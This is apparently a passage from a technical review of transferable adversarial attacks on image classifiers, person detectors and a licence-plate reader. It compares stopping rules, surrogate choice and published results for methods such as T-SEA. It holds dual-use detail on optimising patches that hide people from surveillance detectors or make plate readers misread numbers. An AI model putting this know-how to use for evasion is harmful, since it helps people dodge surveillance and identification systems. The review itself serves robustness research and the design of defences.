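| Term | After 10 iterations | After 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gap between models | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The surrogate loss has fallen by 90%, but the image has moved into a narrower region of low loss, and the theorem's guarantee is weaker. The theorem gives an upper limit on the target loss. Even if that limit had fallen, that wouldn't prove that the attack was improving, because the target loss can rise while staying below it.

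The guarantee is also loose in practice. Leaving out one further positive term and a small correction, the confidence term is

ε_K ≈ √( [(d/2) · log(1 + γ²/ρ²) + log(K/δ)] / [2(K − 1)] )

where d is the number of pixel values, γ is the perturbation budget and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Zheng and colleagues use 200 surrogates in their own attack and look for weak points within half a brightness level of each pixel. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, with a budget of 4 levels and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.32 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. With five surrogates it gives about 2.1, so the bound says nothing. With one surrogate the denominator is zero. The theorem also assumes independently drawn surrogates, whereas the 200 in their attack are successive versions of five networks.

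The bound is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a number to monitor. An attacker can measure the surrogate loss and the sharpness, and could in principle stop when their sum begins to rise. But the attacker can't measure the gap, because it depends on the target.

Zheng and colleagues use sharpness to guide the attack, not to decide when to stop it. After a short initial phase, they take five small steps before each update to find the nearby change that most weakens the attack on the current surrogate. They then compute the update at that weakened point, which pushes the image towards regions where the attack survives small changes. Removing this part of the method lowered average success on 31 target models from 46.1% to 43.6%.

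The choice of surrogates sometimes mattered much more. Removing all the ordinary convolutional networks (the older family of image classifiers) from the surrogates lowered success on targets of that kind by 32.5 points, while removing one of the other three groups lowered success on the matching targets by between 1 and 7 points.

### Attacks that accumulate gradients

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of iterations between 25 and 200 in untargeted attacks. The extra iterations did not help Dong and colleagues' momentum attack or two related attacks that also accumulate gradients across iterations. In their main untargeted comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran all three for ten iterations because more made the results worse.

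They attribute this to "gradient overaccumulation". With the usual decay factor of 1, the newest gradient at iteration 200 is only one of 200 terms in the running sum, so it can hardly change which way a pixel moves if that pixel's earlier gradients mostly agreed. The budget was 4 levels and each step moved a pixel by 2, so many pixels could reach the edge of their range after two steps and then stay there.

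This finding doesn't extend to every attack with momentum. Several targeted attacks in *SoK* used momentum and kept improving well beyond 40 iterations, and Zhao and colleagues' targeted attacks with momentum were still improving at 300. The goal, the loss and the variety of inputs all affect how long momentum remains useful.

Momentum also worked well in Zheng and colleagues' own attack, whose success was highest at 200 iterations, the longest run they tested. That attack uses a different surrogate for each update, so momentum's running sum combines information from many models. Because longer runs also use more surrogates, the result doesn't show that more steps on a fixed set of surrogates would have helped.

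### Changing surrogates between iterations

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, tested a simpler form of rotation. They collected 20 trained classifiers and at each iteration averaged the logits of four drawn at random. Each iteration takes about as much computation as with four fixed surrogates, but over a run the image has to fool many more models.

The attacks were untargeted and ran for ten iterations on 1,000 photographs. The table gives average success on eight targets for three of the eight transfer techniques tested.

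| Technique | Same 4 surrogates | 4 of 20, redrawn each time | All 20 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Gradient smoothing | 79.0% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Random resizing | 86.5% | 90.6% | 96.8% |

Rotation added 8.5 points on average across all eight techniques. Using all 20 models at every iteration was even stronger but took five times as much computation.

A smaller experiment tests rotation more cleanly. Three fixed surrogates gave an average success rate of 30.8% on four defended targets. Drawing three of four surrogates at each iteration gave 35.1%, almost the same as the 35.2% from using all four. An attacker can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a fourth model while computing only three gradients per iteration.

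Rotating the surrogates also helped in longer, targeted attacks. After 100 iterations, attacks using three fixed surrogates succeeded 22.1% of the time against four models trained to resist attack, compared with 33.1% for attacks using three surrogates drawn from a pool of four. Drawing only two from the pool gave a success rate of 30.4% and took about a third less time.

These results show that rotation improves transfer, but they don't show when a rotating attack should stop, because Yang and colleagues fixed the length at ten or 100 iterations in these comparisons. Rotation probably delays overfitting to any one surrogate, but it also makes the surrogate loss harder to interpret, because the loss can jump just because the attack has switched to a model that is harder to fool.

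Rotating the models does offer one useful signal. Yang and colleagues got their best results by using every model once before reusing any. With 20 models and two per iteration, a run of ten iterations uses each model exactly once. The loss on each new pair, measured before the update, therefore shows how the image performs on models that haven't yet influenced it. The software already computes this loss. If the order of the models varied between photographs, averaging the loss at each iteration over many photographs would show whether transfer to new models was still improving. Their algorithm doesn't use this information and returns the image from the last iteration.

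Another remedy is to train the surrogate differently. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and used the network from each epoch as a surrogate. For all ten targets, transfer was best between epochs 51 and 55, just after a planned tenfold cut in the learning rate, the step size for the network's weights. Transfer then declined while the training loss kept falling. When they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak in transfer moved with it.

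The best point to stop training the surrogate was thus almost the same for ten different targets. Gubri and colleagues found that transfer peaked when the loss became less sharp with respect to the network's weights, whereas Zheng and colleagues' sharpness concerns changes to the image. Training the surrogate to stay in flat regions worked better than stopping its training early, by up to 28.8 points, and removed the need to find the best epoch. The attacker still has to decide how many iterations to spend optimising the image on the finished surrogate.

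### Scoring images on models kept out of the optimisation

A more direct approach is to reserve one or more models only for testing. Every ten iterations, for example, the attacker runs the current images through these models and records how many they misclassify. The attack stops after several checks without improvement and returns the images from the best check. Testing needs no gradients, so it adds little computation.

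Using held-out models to decide when to stop would avoid the problem with stopping at first success, because they still classify many images correctly when all the surrogates have failed. It could also detect a decline that the surrogate loss hides. But direct evidence is limited. *Adversarial Example Soups* used a held-out model only to select images for averaging after the runs had ended.

The rule depends on the held-out models responding like the target. Success against a held-out model with ordinary training could keep rising long after success against a resistant target had peaked, as in Xie and colleagues' results. Zheng and colleagues found that the kind of training mattered more than the network design. Removing ordinary surrogates had little effect on transfer to models trained to resist attack, and vice versa. An attacker who knows nothing about the target should therefore hold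 out at least one model of each kind. If the best iteration differs between them, the attacker has to guess which kind the target is or compromise.

A single robustness score probably can't identify a good held-out model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measured how well defended CIFAR-10 models withstood AutoAttack, then used them as surrogates. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor, although correlations near the ends of that range would be moderate. These results concern surrogates, so applying them to held-out models is an inference.

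Holding out a model also means losing a surrogate. In Yang and colleagues' small experiment, going from four fixed surrogates to three reduced success on defended targets from 35.2% to 30.8%. With four models, then, holding one out would help only if the better stopping point raised success by more than 4.4 points. With 20 models the loss should be much smaller, because the benefit of adding more had begun to level off at that number.

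An attacker with few models could get around this by setting aside some photographs for choosing the number of iterations. The attacker would hold out each model in turn and use the others as surrogates, then run the final attack on all the models for the number of iterations that worked best on average. This number might be slightly too low, since an attack on more surrogates tends to overfit more slowly.

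Researchers sometimes choose the number of iterations by testing on the target models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* used 300 because that gave the highest average success on its six commercial models. But the best number varied by model, since going from 300 to 500 raised success on two of them, including GPT-5.4, lowered it on three and left one unchanged. An attacker who can send that many test images to the target can check directly which ones work, and doesn't need a surrogate to decide when to stop.

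## Person-detector patches: overfitting to one detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. To hide people, a patch has to lower the confidence of every box around a person, in photographs the attacker has never seen. The attacker often has only one detector to train on but wants to fool others, so the patch can overfit to that detector as well as to the training photographs.

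In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a patch against YOLOv2, an early member of the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors. The patch is a printed square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

### What the 2019 patch minimises

YOLOv2 divides an image into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions for each cell, or 845 for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. Each prediction gives a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class of object. Thys and colleagues minimised

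L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patches. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. The weights α and β were chosen by trial and error. The total loss can fall because the patch has become smoother or easier to print, so an attacker must check L_obj separately to see whether the patch hides people better.

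The method doesn't need labelled photographs, because the detector first finds the people in each clean image. An attacker could therefore train on footage from the camera they want to evade. The software pastes the patch at a fixed position in the box around each person, rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way, randomly changes its size, brightness and contrast, and adds noise. The Adam optimiser then updates the patch.

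Thys and colleagues tried three versions of L_obj. For each, they measured how many of the people detected in the clean test images the detector still found after the patch was added.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Minimises the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Minimises objectness × "person" score | 39.3% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.5% |

Patches that lowered the "person" score tended to make the detector report a different object. One version came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data include no teddy bears. Minimising objectness avoids this weakness, but their patches still transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design.

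### When a plateau is a saddle point

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the 2019 method's schedule for the learning rate, the optimiser's step size, as plateau-based. *Zeroth order GreedyLR* explains that ReduceLROnPlateau, the standard tool of this kind, lowers the learning rate when a chosen measure, such as the training loss, has levelled off. It normally waits for several epochs without improvement first.

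The idea makes sense near a minimum, where large steps jump back and forth and smaller ones can settle. But a loss can also level off near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. *AutoLRS* (2021) lists saddle points among the loss-surface features that most optimisers have difficulty crossing.

Suppose two numbers, a and b, control a patch, and the loss is 1 + a² − b². The loss has a saddle point at a = b = 0, where it equals 1. Moving a away from 0 raises the loss, and moving b away from 0 lowers it. The table shows ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, which multiplies a by 0.8 and b by 1.2 at each iteration.

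| Iteration | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.002 | 1.107 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.006 | 1.011 |
| 15 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 1.001 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.999 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.991 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.237 | 0.944 |
| 37 | 0.000 | 0.851 | 0.277 |

The loss falls by almost 1 in the first ten iterations and by only 0.02 in the next fifteen. Most of the remaining improvement comes after iteration 30. If a plateau rule cut the learning rate tenfold at iteration 15, b would grow by 2% per iteration instead of 20%. The run would then need about 203 more iterations, instead of 22, to reach a loss of 0.277. The loss would look even flatter, which could trigger another cut.

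A stopping rule based on a flat loss would have the same problem, and it is especially unreliable after the learning rate has fallen. Small steps barely change the loss, even when the patch is far from optimal, so the curve may be flat only because the steps are small.

Adam would leave this saddle much sooner, because it enlarges steps for pixels whose gradients are consistently small. The example shows how the problem arises, but not how much it slowed the 2019 patch. Huang and colleagues' evidence is that the detection loss fell further under their revised schedule, which suggests the old one cut the learning rate too early. However, a long, gentle slope could have had the same effect as a saddle point.

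### The revised rule and its missing absolute values

Huang and colleagues compare the mean loss in each epoch, ℓ_t, with the mean loss in the epoch before. As printed, their rule multiplies the learning rate by a decay factor μ if

ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1} < ε₁ and (ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) / ℓ_t < ε₂

with both thresholds set to 0.0001. This can't be what they intended. If the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the difference is −0.05 and the ratio is −0.2. Both are below 0.0001, so the rule would reduce the learning rate after an excellent epoch. If the loss rose from 0.25 to 0.30, the rule would leave it alone. With a decay factor of 0.9, fifty improving epochs would shrink the learning rate to about 0.5% of its starting value.

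The likely correction comes from another paper by one of the same researchers, Huanran Chen. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrap Generalization Ability from Loss Landscape Perspective*, use the same pair of tests to train image classifiers, but with absolute values:

|ℓ_{t−1} − ℓ_t| < ε₁ and |(ℓ_{t−1} − ℓ_t) / ℓ_t| < ε₂

They call this the adaptive learning rate scheduler (ALRS). It reduces the learning rate only when the loss has barely moved in either direction, which fits Huang and colleagues' stated aim of lowering the rate more steadily. T-SEA appears to use the corrected form, but this is inferred from the related paper and not confirmed by T-SEA's code.

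With thresholds as small as T-SEA's, the corrected rule would rarely cut the learning rate. If the mean loss is 0.2, the ratio test requires a change of less than 0.00002. Suppose random placement alone makes the mean loss vary between epochs with a standard deviation of 0.005. Even after the patch had stopped improving, the chance of such a small change would be about 0.2% per epoch. That is roughly two cuts in 1,000 epochs, so the learning rate would stay high for almost the whole run.

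That may be an advantage. Chen (2024) summarises ALRS, in slides on this line of work titled *Loss Landscape and Generalization*, as using a large learning rate and reducing it as slowly as possible. The reasoning is that large steps keep the patch from settling in a narrow dip in the loss, so it should end up in one of the broad regions that favour transfer.

Chen and colleagues also use the learning rate to decide when to stop, ending each stage of training once the rate falls below a minimum rather than after a set number of epochs. In their first stage, the rate starts at 0.1, each cut multiplies it by 0.9, and the minimum is 0.0001, so training ends after 66 cuts. The flat epochs don't have to be consecutive, so training continues for longer than it would under a rule that stops at the first plateau. T-SEA instead runs for a fixed number of epochs.

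### Treating the detector as training data

Huang and colleagues treat the surrogate detector as part of the training data, along with the photographs, as Dong and colleagues did with classifiers. On this view, a patch trained on one detector is like a network trained on a single kind of photograph, so the usual remedies for overfitting should help.

T-SEA trains on 614 photographs from the INRIA collection of pedestrian images, in batches of eight, for up to 1,000 epochs. The loop works as follows:

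1. Take a batch of photographs and alter them slightly.
2. Run the detector to find the people.
3. Paste the patch at the centre of each person's box, usually with part of it covered.
4. Run a randomly disturbed version of the detector and average its confidence.
5. Update the patch to lower that confidence.
6. After the last batch of the epoch, adjust the learning rate.

An epoch contains about 77 updates, so a full run has about 77,000. The loop ends when it reaches the maximum number of epochs. It doesn't check for success or test the patch on held-out images or detectors.

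Huang and colleagues justify their additions with a standard bound from learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − σ, the average loss on new data satisfies

R_D ≤ R_S + √( (log c + log(1/σ)) / N )

R_S is the average training loss, N is the number of training examples, and c measures the complexity of whatever the optimiser is training. More iterations can lower only R_S. The attacker needs more examples or a less complex patch to reduce the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The bound on unseen classifiers discussed earlier also includes the sharpness of the loss.

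For a patch, each training example is a photograph paired with a detector. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, but all 614 pairs contain the same detector, so they provide very little information about other detectors. The bound is also very loose. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 adjustable values. If c counts the possible patches at 256 brightness levels, the last term is about 49, even though the confidence loss can't exceed 1. Like Zheng and colleagues' bound, it can be used to find possible remedies but not to predict transfer.

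### Three kinds of random change

In T-SEA, Huang and colleagues vary the photographs by cropping, resizing, rotating, flipping and recolouring them, mildly enough that the results still look like natural scenes. This can make the patch less dependent on the exact framing and lighting of the 614 originals.

To vary the detector, they use ShakeDrop, a technique for training networks. Many networks contain residual blocks, which compute a correction F(z) and add it to their input z. ShakeDrop changes the size of the correction:

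output = z + (β + α − βα) · F(z)

Here β is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and α is a random number between 0 and 2. When β is 1, the factor in brackets equals 1 and the block works normally. When β is 0, the factor equals α. If z is 10 and F(z) is 4, the normal output is 14, but an α of 0.5 gives 12 and 1.8 gives 17.2. The software draws β again for the gradient calculation, so the gradient may not match the output exactly.

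Every pass uses a slightly different detector, so a patch that depends on one precise combination of internal signals will often fail. But all these versions share the same weights and layout, so they are a poor substitute for a detector with a different design. The method also can't be applied directly to transformers.

Before the patch is pasted onto a person, patch cutout has a 90% chance of covering a square of it with plain grey. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so it hides up to 16% of the area, in a different place each time. If most of the effect came from one small pattern, the detector's confidence would jump whenever the square covered it, so the optimiser has to spread the effect over the whole patch.

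Cutout penalises patches that depend too heavily on one area. Huang and colleagues describe it as reducing the patch's complexity, but this isn't literally true because the finished patch still uses all 270,000 values.

### How much of the effect carries over

Huang and colleagues tested finished patches on 288 other INRIA photographs using mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They treated the detector's own results on the clean photographs as the right answers, so the score without a patch is 100%, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

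They trained patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. The table gives the mAP on the detector used for training and the average on the other seven.

| Trained on | 2019 method, same detector | 2019 method, other seven | T-SEA, same detector | T-SEA, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66% | 36.46% | 1.73% | 9.16% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89% | 57.19% | 5.76% | 40.28% |
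| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.39% | 61.83% | 0.51% | 47.93% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67% | 36.17% | 4.22% | 14.18% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.50% | 55.90% | 4.11% | 42.35% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39% | 48.25% | 1.37% | 19.59% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.62% | 26.75% | 3.08% | 10.91% |
| SSD | 15.10% | 51.61% | 5.13% | 19.29% |

Any patch covers part of a person, so some of the fall in mAP would occur without optimisation. With a plain grey patch of the same size, mAP was 81.86% on YOLOv5 and averaged 72.9% on the other seven detectors. Compared with the grey patch, the 2019 patch trained on YOLOv5 lowered mAP by 68 points on YOLOv5 and by 25 points on the others, so about 36% of its effect transferred. The T-SEA patch lowered mAP by 80 and 53 points respectively, so about 66% of its effect transferred.

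A patch's score on its training detector is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Under both methods, the patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny gave the lowest mAP on its own detector and the highest on the other seven. On those seven, the 2019 version lowered mAP by only 11 points more than a plain grey patch did. An attacker who stopped when the training detector's mAP fell below 2% would have accepted this patch and rejected the one trained on Faster R-CNN, which transferred best of all the 2019 patches.

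The update rule also affects transfer. Adam is one of the weaker choices for the 2019 method on YOLOv5. Replacing it with Kurakin and colleagues' signed steps reduced the average on the other detectors from 48.25% to 32.93%, and Dong and colleagues' momentum method gave 33.51%. T-SEA improved on the 2019 method with all five update rules tested, but its advantage was 14 points with signed steps, compared with 29 with Adam.

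A patch that hides people in one collection of photographs may not hide them in another. When Huang and colleagues tested the T-SEA patch on people in COCO, a more varied collection, YOLOv5's mAP was 37.28%, compared with 1.37% on INRIA. On images from surveillance cameras it was 38.71%, making T-SEA slightly less effective than the 2019 patch, which gave 38.07%. The other detectors' average mAP was still much lower with T-SEA, at 19.91% against 34.08% with the 2019 patch. Without a grey control for these images, it is hard to separate overfitting to INRIA from a difference in scene difficulty.

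### Where the improvement came from

Before adding the random changes, Huang and colleagues made an "enhanced baseline" by revising the learning rate schedule and reducing the length of the patch used in training from 0.2 to 0.15 of the length of the person's box. They argue that a patch trained at a smaller size has to rely on broad patterns, which survive when the patch appears small. They write in a figure caption that a larger size works better, but their main text and settings support the smaller one.

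Their results for patches trained on YOLOv2 separate these adjustments from the rest of T-SEA.

| Method | YOLOv2 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 67.75% | 75.0% |
| 2019 method | 5.66% | 36.46% |
| Enhanced baseline | 3.61% | 16.59% |
| Full T-SEA | 1.73% | 9.16% |

The two adjustments account for about 20 of the 27 points that T-SEA gained on the other detectors. The random changes, which give the method its name ("self-ensemble attack"), account for the other 7. The 2019 patch may have transferred poorly partly because its optimisation slowed too early, rather than because it ran too long. But these figures don't separate the effect of the new schedule from that of the smaller patch, and Huang and colleagues compare the two only through curves recorded during training.

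Their ablation, which tests one component at a time, uses YOLOv5 and seems to give the random changes a much larger role.

| Method | YOLOv5 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| "Enhanced baseline" | 13.39% | 48.25% |
| With image changes | 18.47% | 42.42% |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54% | 39.40% |
| With patch cutout | 6.80% | 32.54% |
| With all three | 1.37% | 19.59% |

The baseline figures are identical to those for the 2019 method on YOLOv5. Either Huang and colleagues added the components to the 2019 method and labelled the row wrongly, or they copied the wrong figures into it. In the second case, each component's apparent gain also includes the effect of the schedule and the patch size. Those two adjustments alone made a 20-point difference on YOLOv2, so the error could be large.

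The comparison between components doesn't depend on that row. Cutout gave the best result on both YOLOv5 and the other detectors. Changing the images gave the worst result of the three on YOLOv5, and if the first row is the starting point, it weakened the patch there while improving transfer. A rule based only on the surrogate would count that change as a step backwards.

### Detector patches in 2026

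Researchers still use T-SEA to test defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) includes three versions of it, with different update rules, because of its strong performance. Newer attacks also borrow from it.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,000 epochs, used ALRS to adjust the step size and trained one patch on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their "patch cropping" replaces a random square of the patch with a constant value, which is essentially cutout. They tested on COCO, this time scoring every class of object.

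| Version | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |
| Without cutout | 23.84% | 29.90% | 33.10% |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 25.04% | 37.81% | 31.87% |

Cutout improved the result on SSD by one point, far less than the 16 points that T-SEA's ablation suggests. Training on two detectors may already prevent some of the overfitting that cutout is meant to reduce, and the wrong baseline may have inflated the T-SEA figure.

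Zhu and colleagues also found that T-SEA did slightly worse than the 2019 method when both patches were optimised on YOLOv5, leaving an average mAP of 34.23% on COCO against 32.09%. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' results on people in COCO, where T-SEA was better on YOLOv5 and on the other detectors. Scoring all classes instead of only people may explain the reversal, but the reversal does show that T-SEA's advantage depends on the test.

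A much shorter run can also produce a strong patch. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, trained a patch for 25 epochs. Their loss trains the patch to lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes away from people, and interfere with the step that removes duplicate boxes. Against YOLOv5 on the INRIA dataset, the patch reduced mAP to 6.19%. They report 8.76% for T-SEA on the same detector, but Huang and colleagues measured 1.37%, so the two papers' figures can't safely be compared.

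Yan and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds and got similar convergence curves and final scores. They also found that more iterations made the attack stronger. Both experiments measured mAP on YOLOv5, the detector they were attacking. The similar results across seeds are evidence that the optimisation is stable, but they don't show that the patches transfer well to other detectors, because all four runs could have overfit to YOLOv5.

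Their results across detectors are hard to interpret because the text contradicts the table's headings about which detectors they trained patches on and which they tested them on. A patch trained on YOLOv5 left the other seven detectors at an average of 7.7% according to the headings, but 18.7% according to the text. The text seems more likely to be right, because the scores listed under Faster R-CNN are high in every row, as they would be if it were a difficult target.

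In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied how patches transfer within the YOLO family. They trained a patch on YOLOv10, retrained the detector to resist it, trained a new patch on the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12.

When each round of hardening used only the latest patches, second-round patches worked much better on these detectors than first-round patches, but patches from later rounds tended to be weaker again. Bayer and colleagues suggest this is because less hardened detectors are more similar internally to ordinary ones. When the hardening also included all the earlier patches, transfer improved overall, though unevenly. Repeatedly changing the surrogate can therefore help or hurt transfer, as extra iterations can.

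Bayer and colleagues trained each patch for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after every 50. This schedule doesn't depend on the loss, so a stall at a saddle point can't be mistaken for convergence and trigger a reduction. The rate can still drop at a bad time, and they acknowledge that a different number of epochs or starting rate might have produced stronger patches.

None of these three 2026 studies measures which epoch gives the best transfer. Zhu et al. and Bayer et al. report transfer only for finished patches, and Yan et al. vary the number of iterations only on the detector under attack. A patch at epoch 300 might have fooled other detectors more often than the one at epoch 1,000, or transfer might still have been improving when training ended.

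The measurement would add about 3% to the number of detector passes in a T-SEA run. The run passes each of its 614 photographs through the detector twice per epoch, or about 1.2 million passes in 1,000 epochs. Saving the patch every 50 epochs and testing each copy on seven other detectors with 288 photographs would take about 40,000 more. An attacker who chooses the best epoch this way should keep at least one further detector and a separate set of photographs for the final test, because the chosen patch's score could otherwise be partly due to luck.

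## A licence-plate patch: stopping on held-out images

In their April 2026 licence-plate study, Kalidasu and Ganapathy scored each patch after every epoch on photographs not used in the optimisation. Each patch is a patterned rim around a number plate, and the target is fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader in which one network finds the plate and another reads the characters. The researchers optimised one patch to disrupt the reading in any way and another to make the software report a particular false number.

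The dataset contained 300 photographs of one car, 60 of them held out. After each epoch, or pass through the other 240, the software measured the loss on the held-out 60 (the validation loss). It halved the learning rate after 5 epochs without improvement in this loss, and ended the run after 20 epochs without improvement or 100 epochs in total.

The rule, called patience-based early stopping, comes from neural network training. The patience is the number of epochs without improvement that the rule allows, here 20. By the end of those 20 epochs, the software has already cut the learning rate to an eighth and tried five epochs at that rate, so large steps alone are unlikely to have caused the stall.

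### Ten epochs under a patience rule

The invented run below uses shorter limits. The learning rate halves after 2 epochs without improvement and the run ends after 4.

| Epoch | Validation loss | Best so far | Epochs without improvement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1 | |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 2 | Halve the learning rate |
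| 6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 1 | |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 2 | Halve the learning rate |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 3 | |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 4 | Stop |

The attacker should keep the patch from epoch 6, which has a loss of 0.61, not the one from epoch 10. A patience rule ends a run only after several epochs without improvement, so the last patch is never better on the held-out images than the best one saved.

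With a patience of 2, the run would have ended at epoch 5 and kept the patch from epoch 3, missing the improvement at epoch 6. *path_boost* (2026), a paper on a package for making predictions from graph data, gives 20 to 50 as examples of a patience long enough to ignore small fluctuations. Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested their finished patches on 358 other photographs.

The measure used to stop a run can differ from the one used to pick the best epoch. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained networks to the end of a fixed budget and then worked out what early stopping with a patience of 20 would have done. For image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, choosing the epoch by validation loss could lose 18% of the best accuracy seen during the run (the 95th percentile of the drop in accuracy), with or without early stopping. Choosing by validation accuracy reduced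 this to 2% after a full run and 3% with early stopping.

On tabular data, though, the corresponding figure for accuracy rose from 10% to 20% when accuracy also decided when to stop. Those runs could last 20,000 epochs, so a patience of 20 was very short. Accuracy on 60 held-out photographs can also change only in steps of 1.7 percentage points, so it may stay level for many epochs while the loss is still falling. For a patch, it seems sensible to use the loss to decide when to stop and then choose among the saved patches by the number of misread plates, although Apicella and colleagues tested networks, not patches.

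### Why the run never stopped early

Kalidasu and Ganapathy's optimisation ran for all 100 epochs without stopping early when they used both a smoothness penalty and perspective-aware training, which tilts the patch to match the plate in each photograph. The best epoch must have been the 81st or later, because 20 epochs without improvement would have ended the run.

One explanation is that the patch had not yet begun to overfit to its 240 photographs. Another, which may also be true, is that the budget ran out before the patch had finished improving. The 240 photographs fill only four batches, so 100 epochs amount to about 400 updates, compared with about 77,000 in a full T-SEA run. The patch might have kept improving for hundreds more epochs, or started to overfit at epoch 130. Running it for 200 epochs would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

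The rule as described also counts any improvement, however small. When the learning rate halves, a loss that was jumping around a low point can settle slightly lower, which resets the count. A gain of 0.0001 every 19 epochs would keep the run going indefinitely. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025), which describes an attack on speech recognition, avoids this problem by requiring a minimum decrease in the validation loss. It uses a patience of 5 and a cap of 30 iterations.

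The smoothness penalty can hide a stall too if the validation loss includes it, as with the combined loss of the 2019 person-hiding patch.

### What the held-out photographs revealed

The held-out photographs were more informative when Kalidasu and Ganapathy removed parts of the method. Without the smoothness penalty, the final validation loss was much further from the training loss, the usual sign of overfitting to the training images.

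On the test photographs, with the patch added digitally, the full method reduced correct readings by 72.5%. Without the penalty, correct readings nearly doubled, which implies a reduction of only about 45%, and the impersonation patch, meant to produce a false number, failed almost completely. Removing the perspective step instead weakened the disruption patch about as much and cut successful impersonations by 70%.

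*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a similar effect in patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. In digital tests, the patch lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 33% without a smoothness penalty, by 81% with a moderate one and by 47% with the heaviest. Too much smoothing made the patch almost uniform in colour.

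Early stopping could not have replaced the penalty, because it can only select from the patches a run produces, while the penalty changes what those patches are.

### Changing the images instead of stopping

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, argue that a patch optimised to convergence comes to depend on the images used to make it. Their method, Incremental Patch Generation, draws about 550 photographs at random from a pool of 23,453, optimises the patch on them for 200 epochs and saves a copy. It then draws a new batch, resets the learning rate and continues from the same patch.

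The method was tested on patches that hide objects from the detector YOLOv5. The success rate is the share of objects the detector misses in images that weren't used to make the patches. Where there are several patches, the rate is averaged over all of them.

| Method | Patches | Total hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, whole pool | 1 | 49.4 | 66.9% |
| Incremental, about 550 images per draw | 25 | 112.6 | 60.0% |
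| Incremental, about 250 images per draw | 25 | 52.3 | 57.9% |

The conventional patch did better on new images, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that it had overfitted. If anything, the result suggests that using more images helps. The incremental method's advantage is speed. It takes 4.5 hours per patch instead of 49.4, which matters for adversarial training because that needs many patches.

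The success rates also include objects that YOLOv5 would have missed anyway. In a later test, it missed 52.5% of objects when the patch was random noise. If that figure holds for the main test, optimisation added about 14 percentage points for the conventional patch and 7.5 for the incremental ones.

Lee and colleagues call their patches better generalised because the 25 patches produce a wider spread of internal signals in the detector. This spread measures variety among the patches, not success on new images. That variety also gave limited protection in adversarial training. After YOLOv5 trained on incremental patches, the success rate of those patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, but newly made ones still succeeded 58.8% of the time, so the detector had largely overfitted to the patches it had seen.

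### New images, same model

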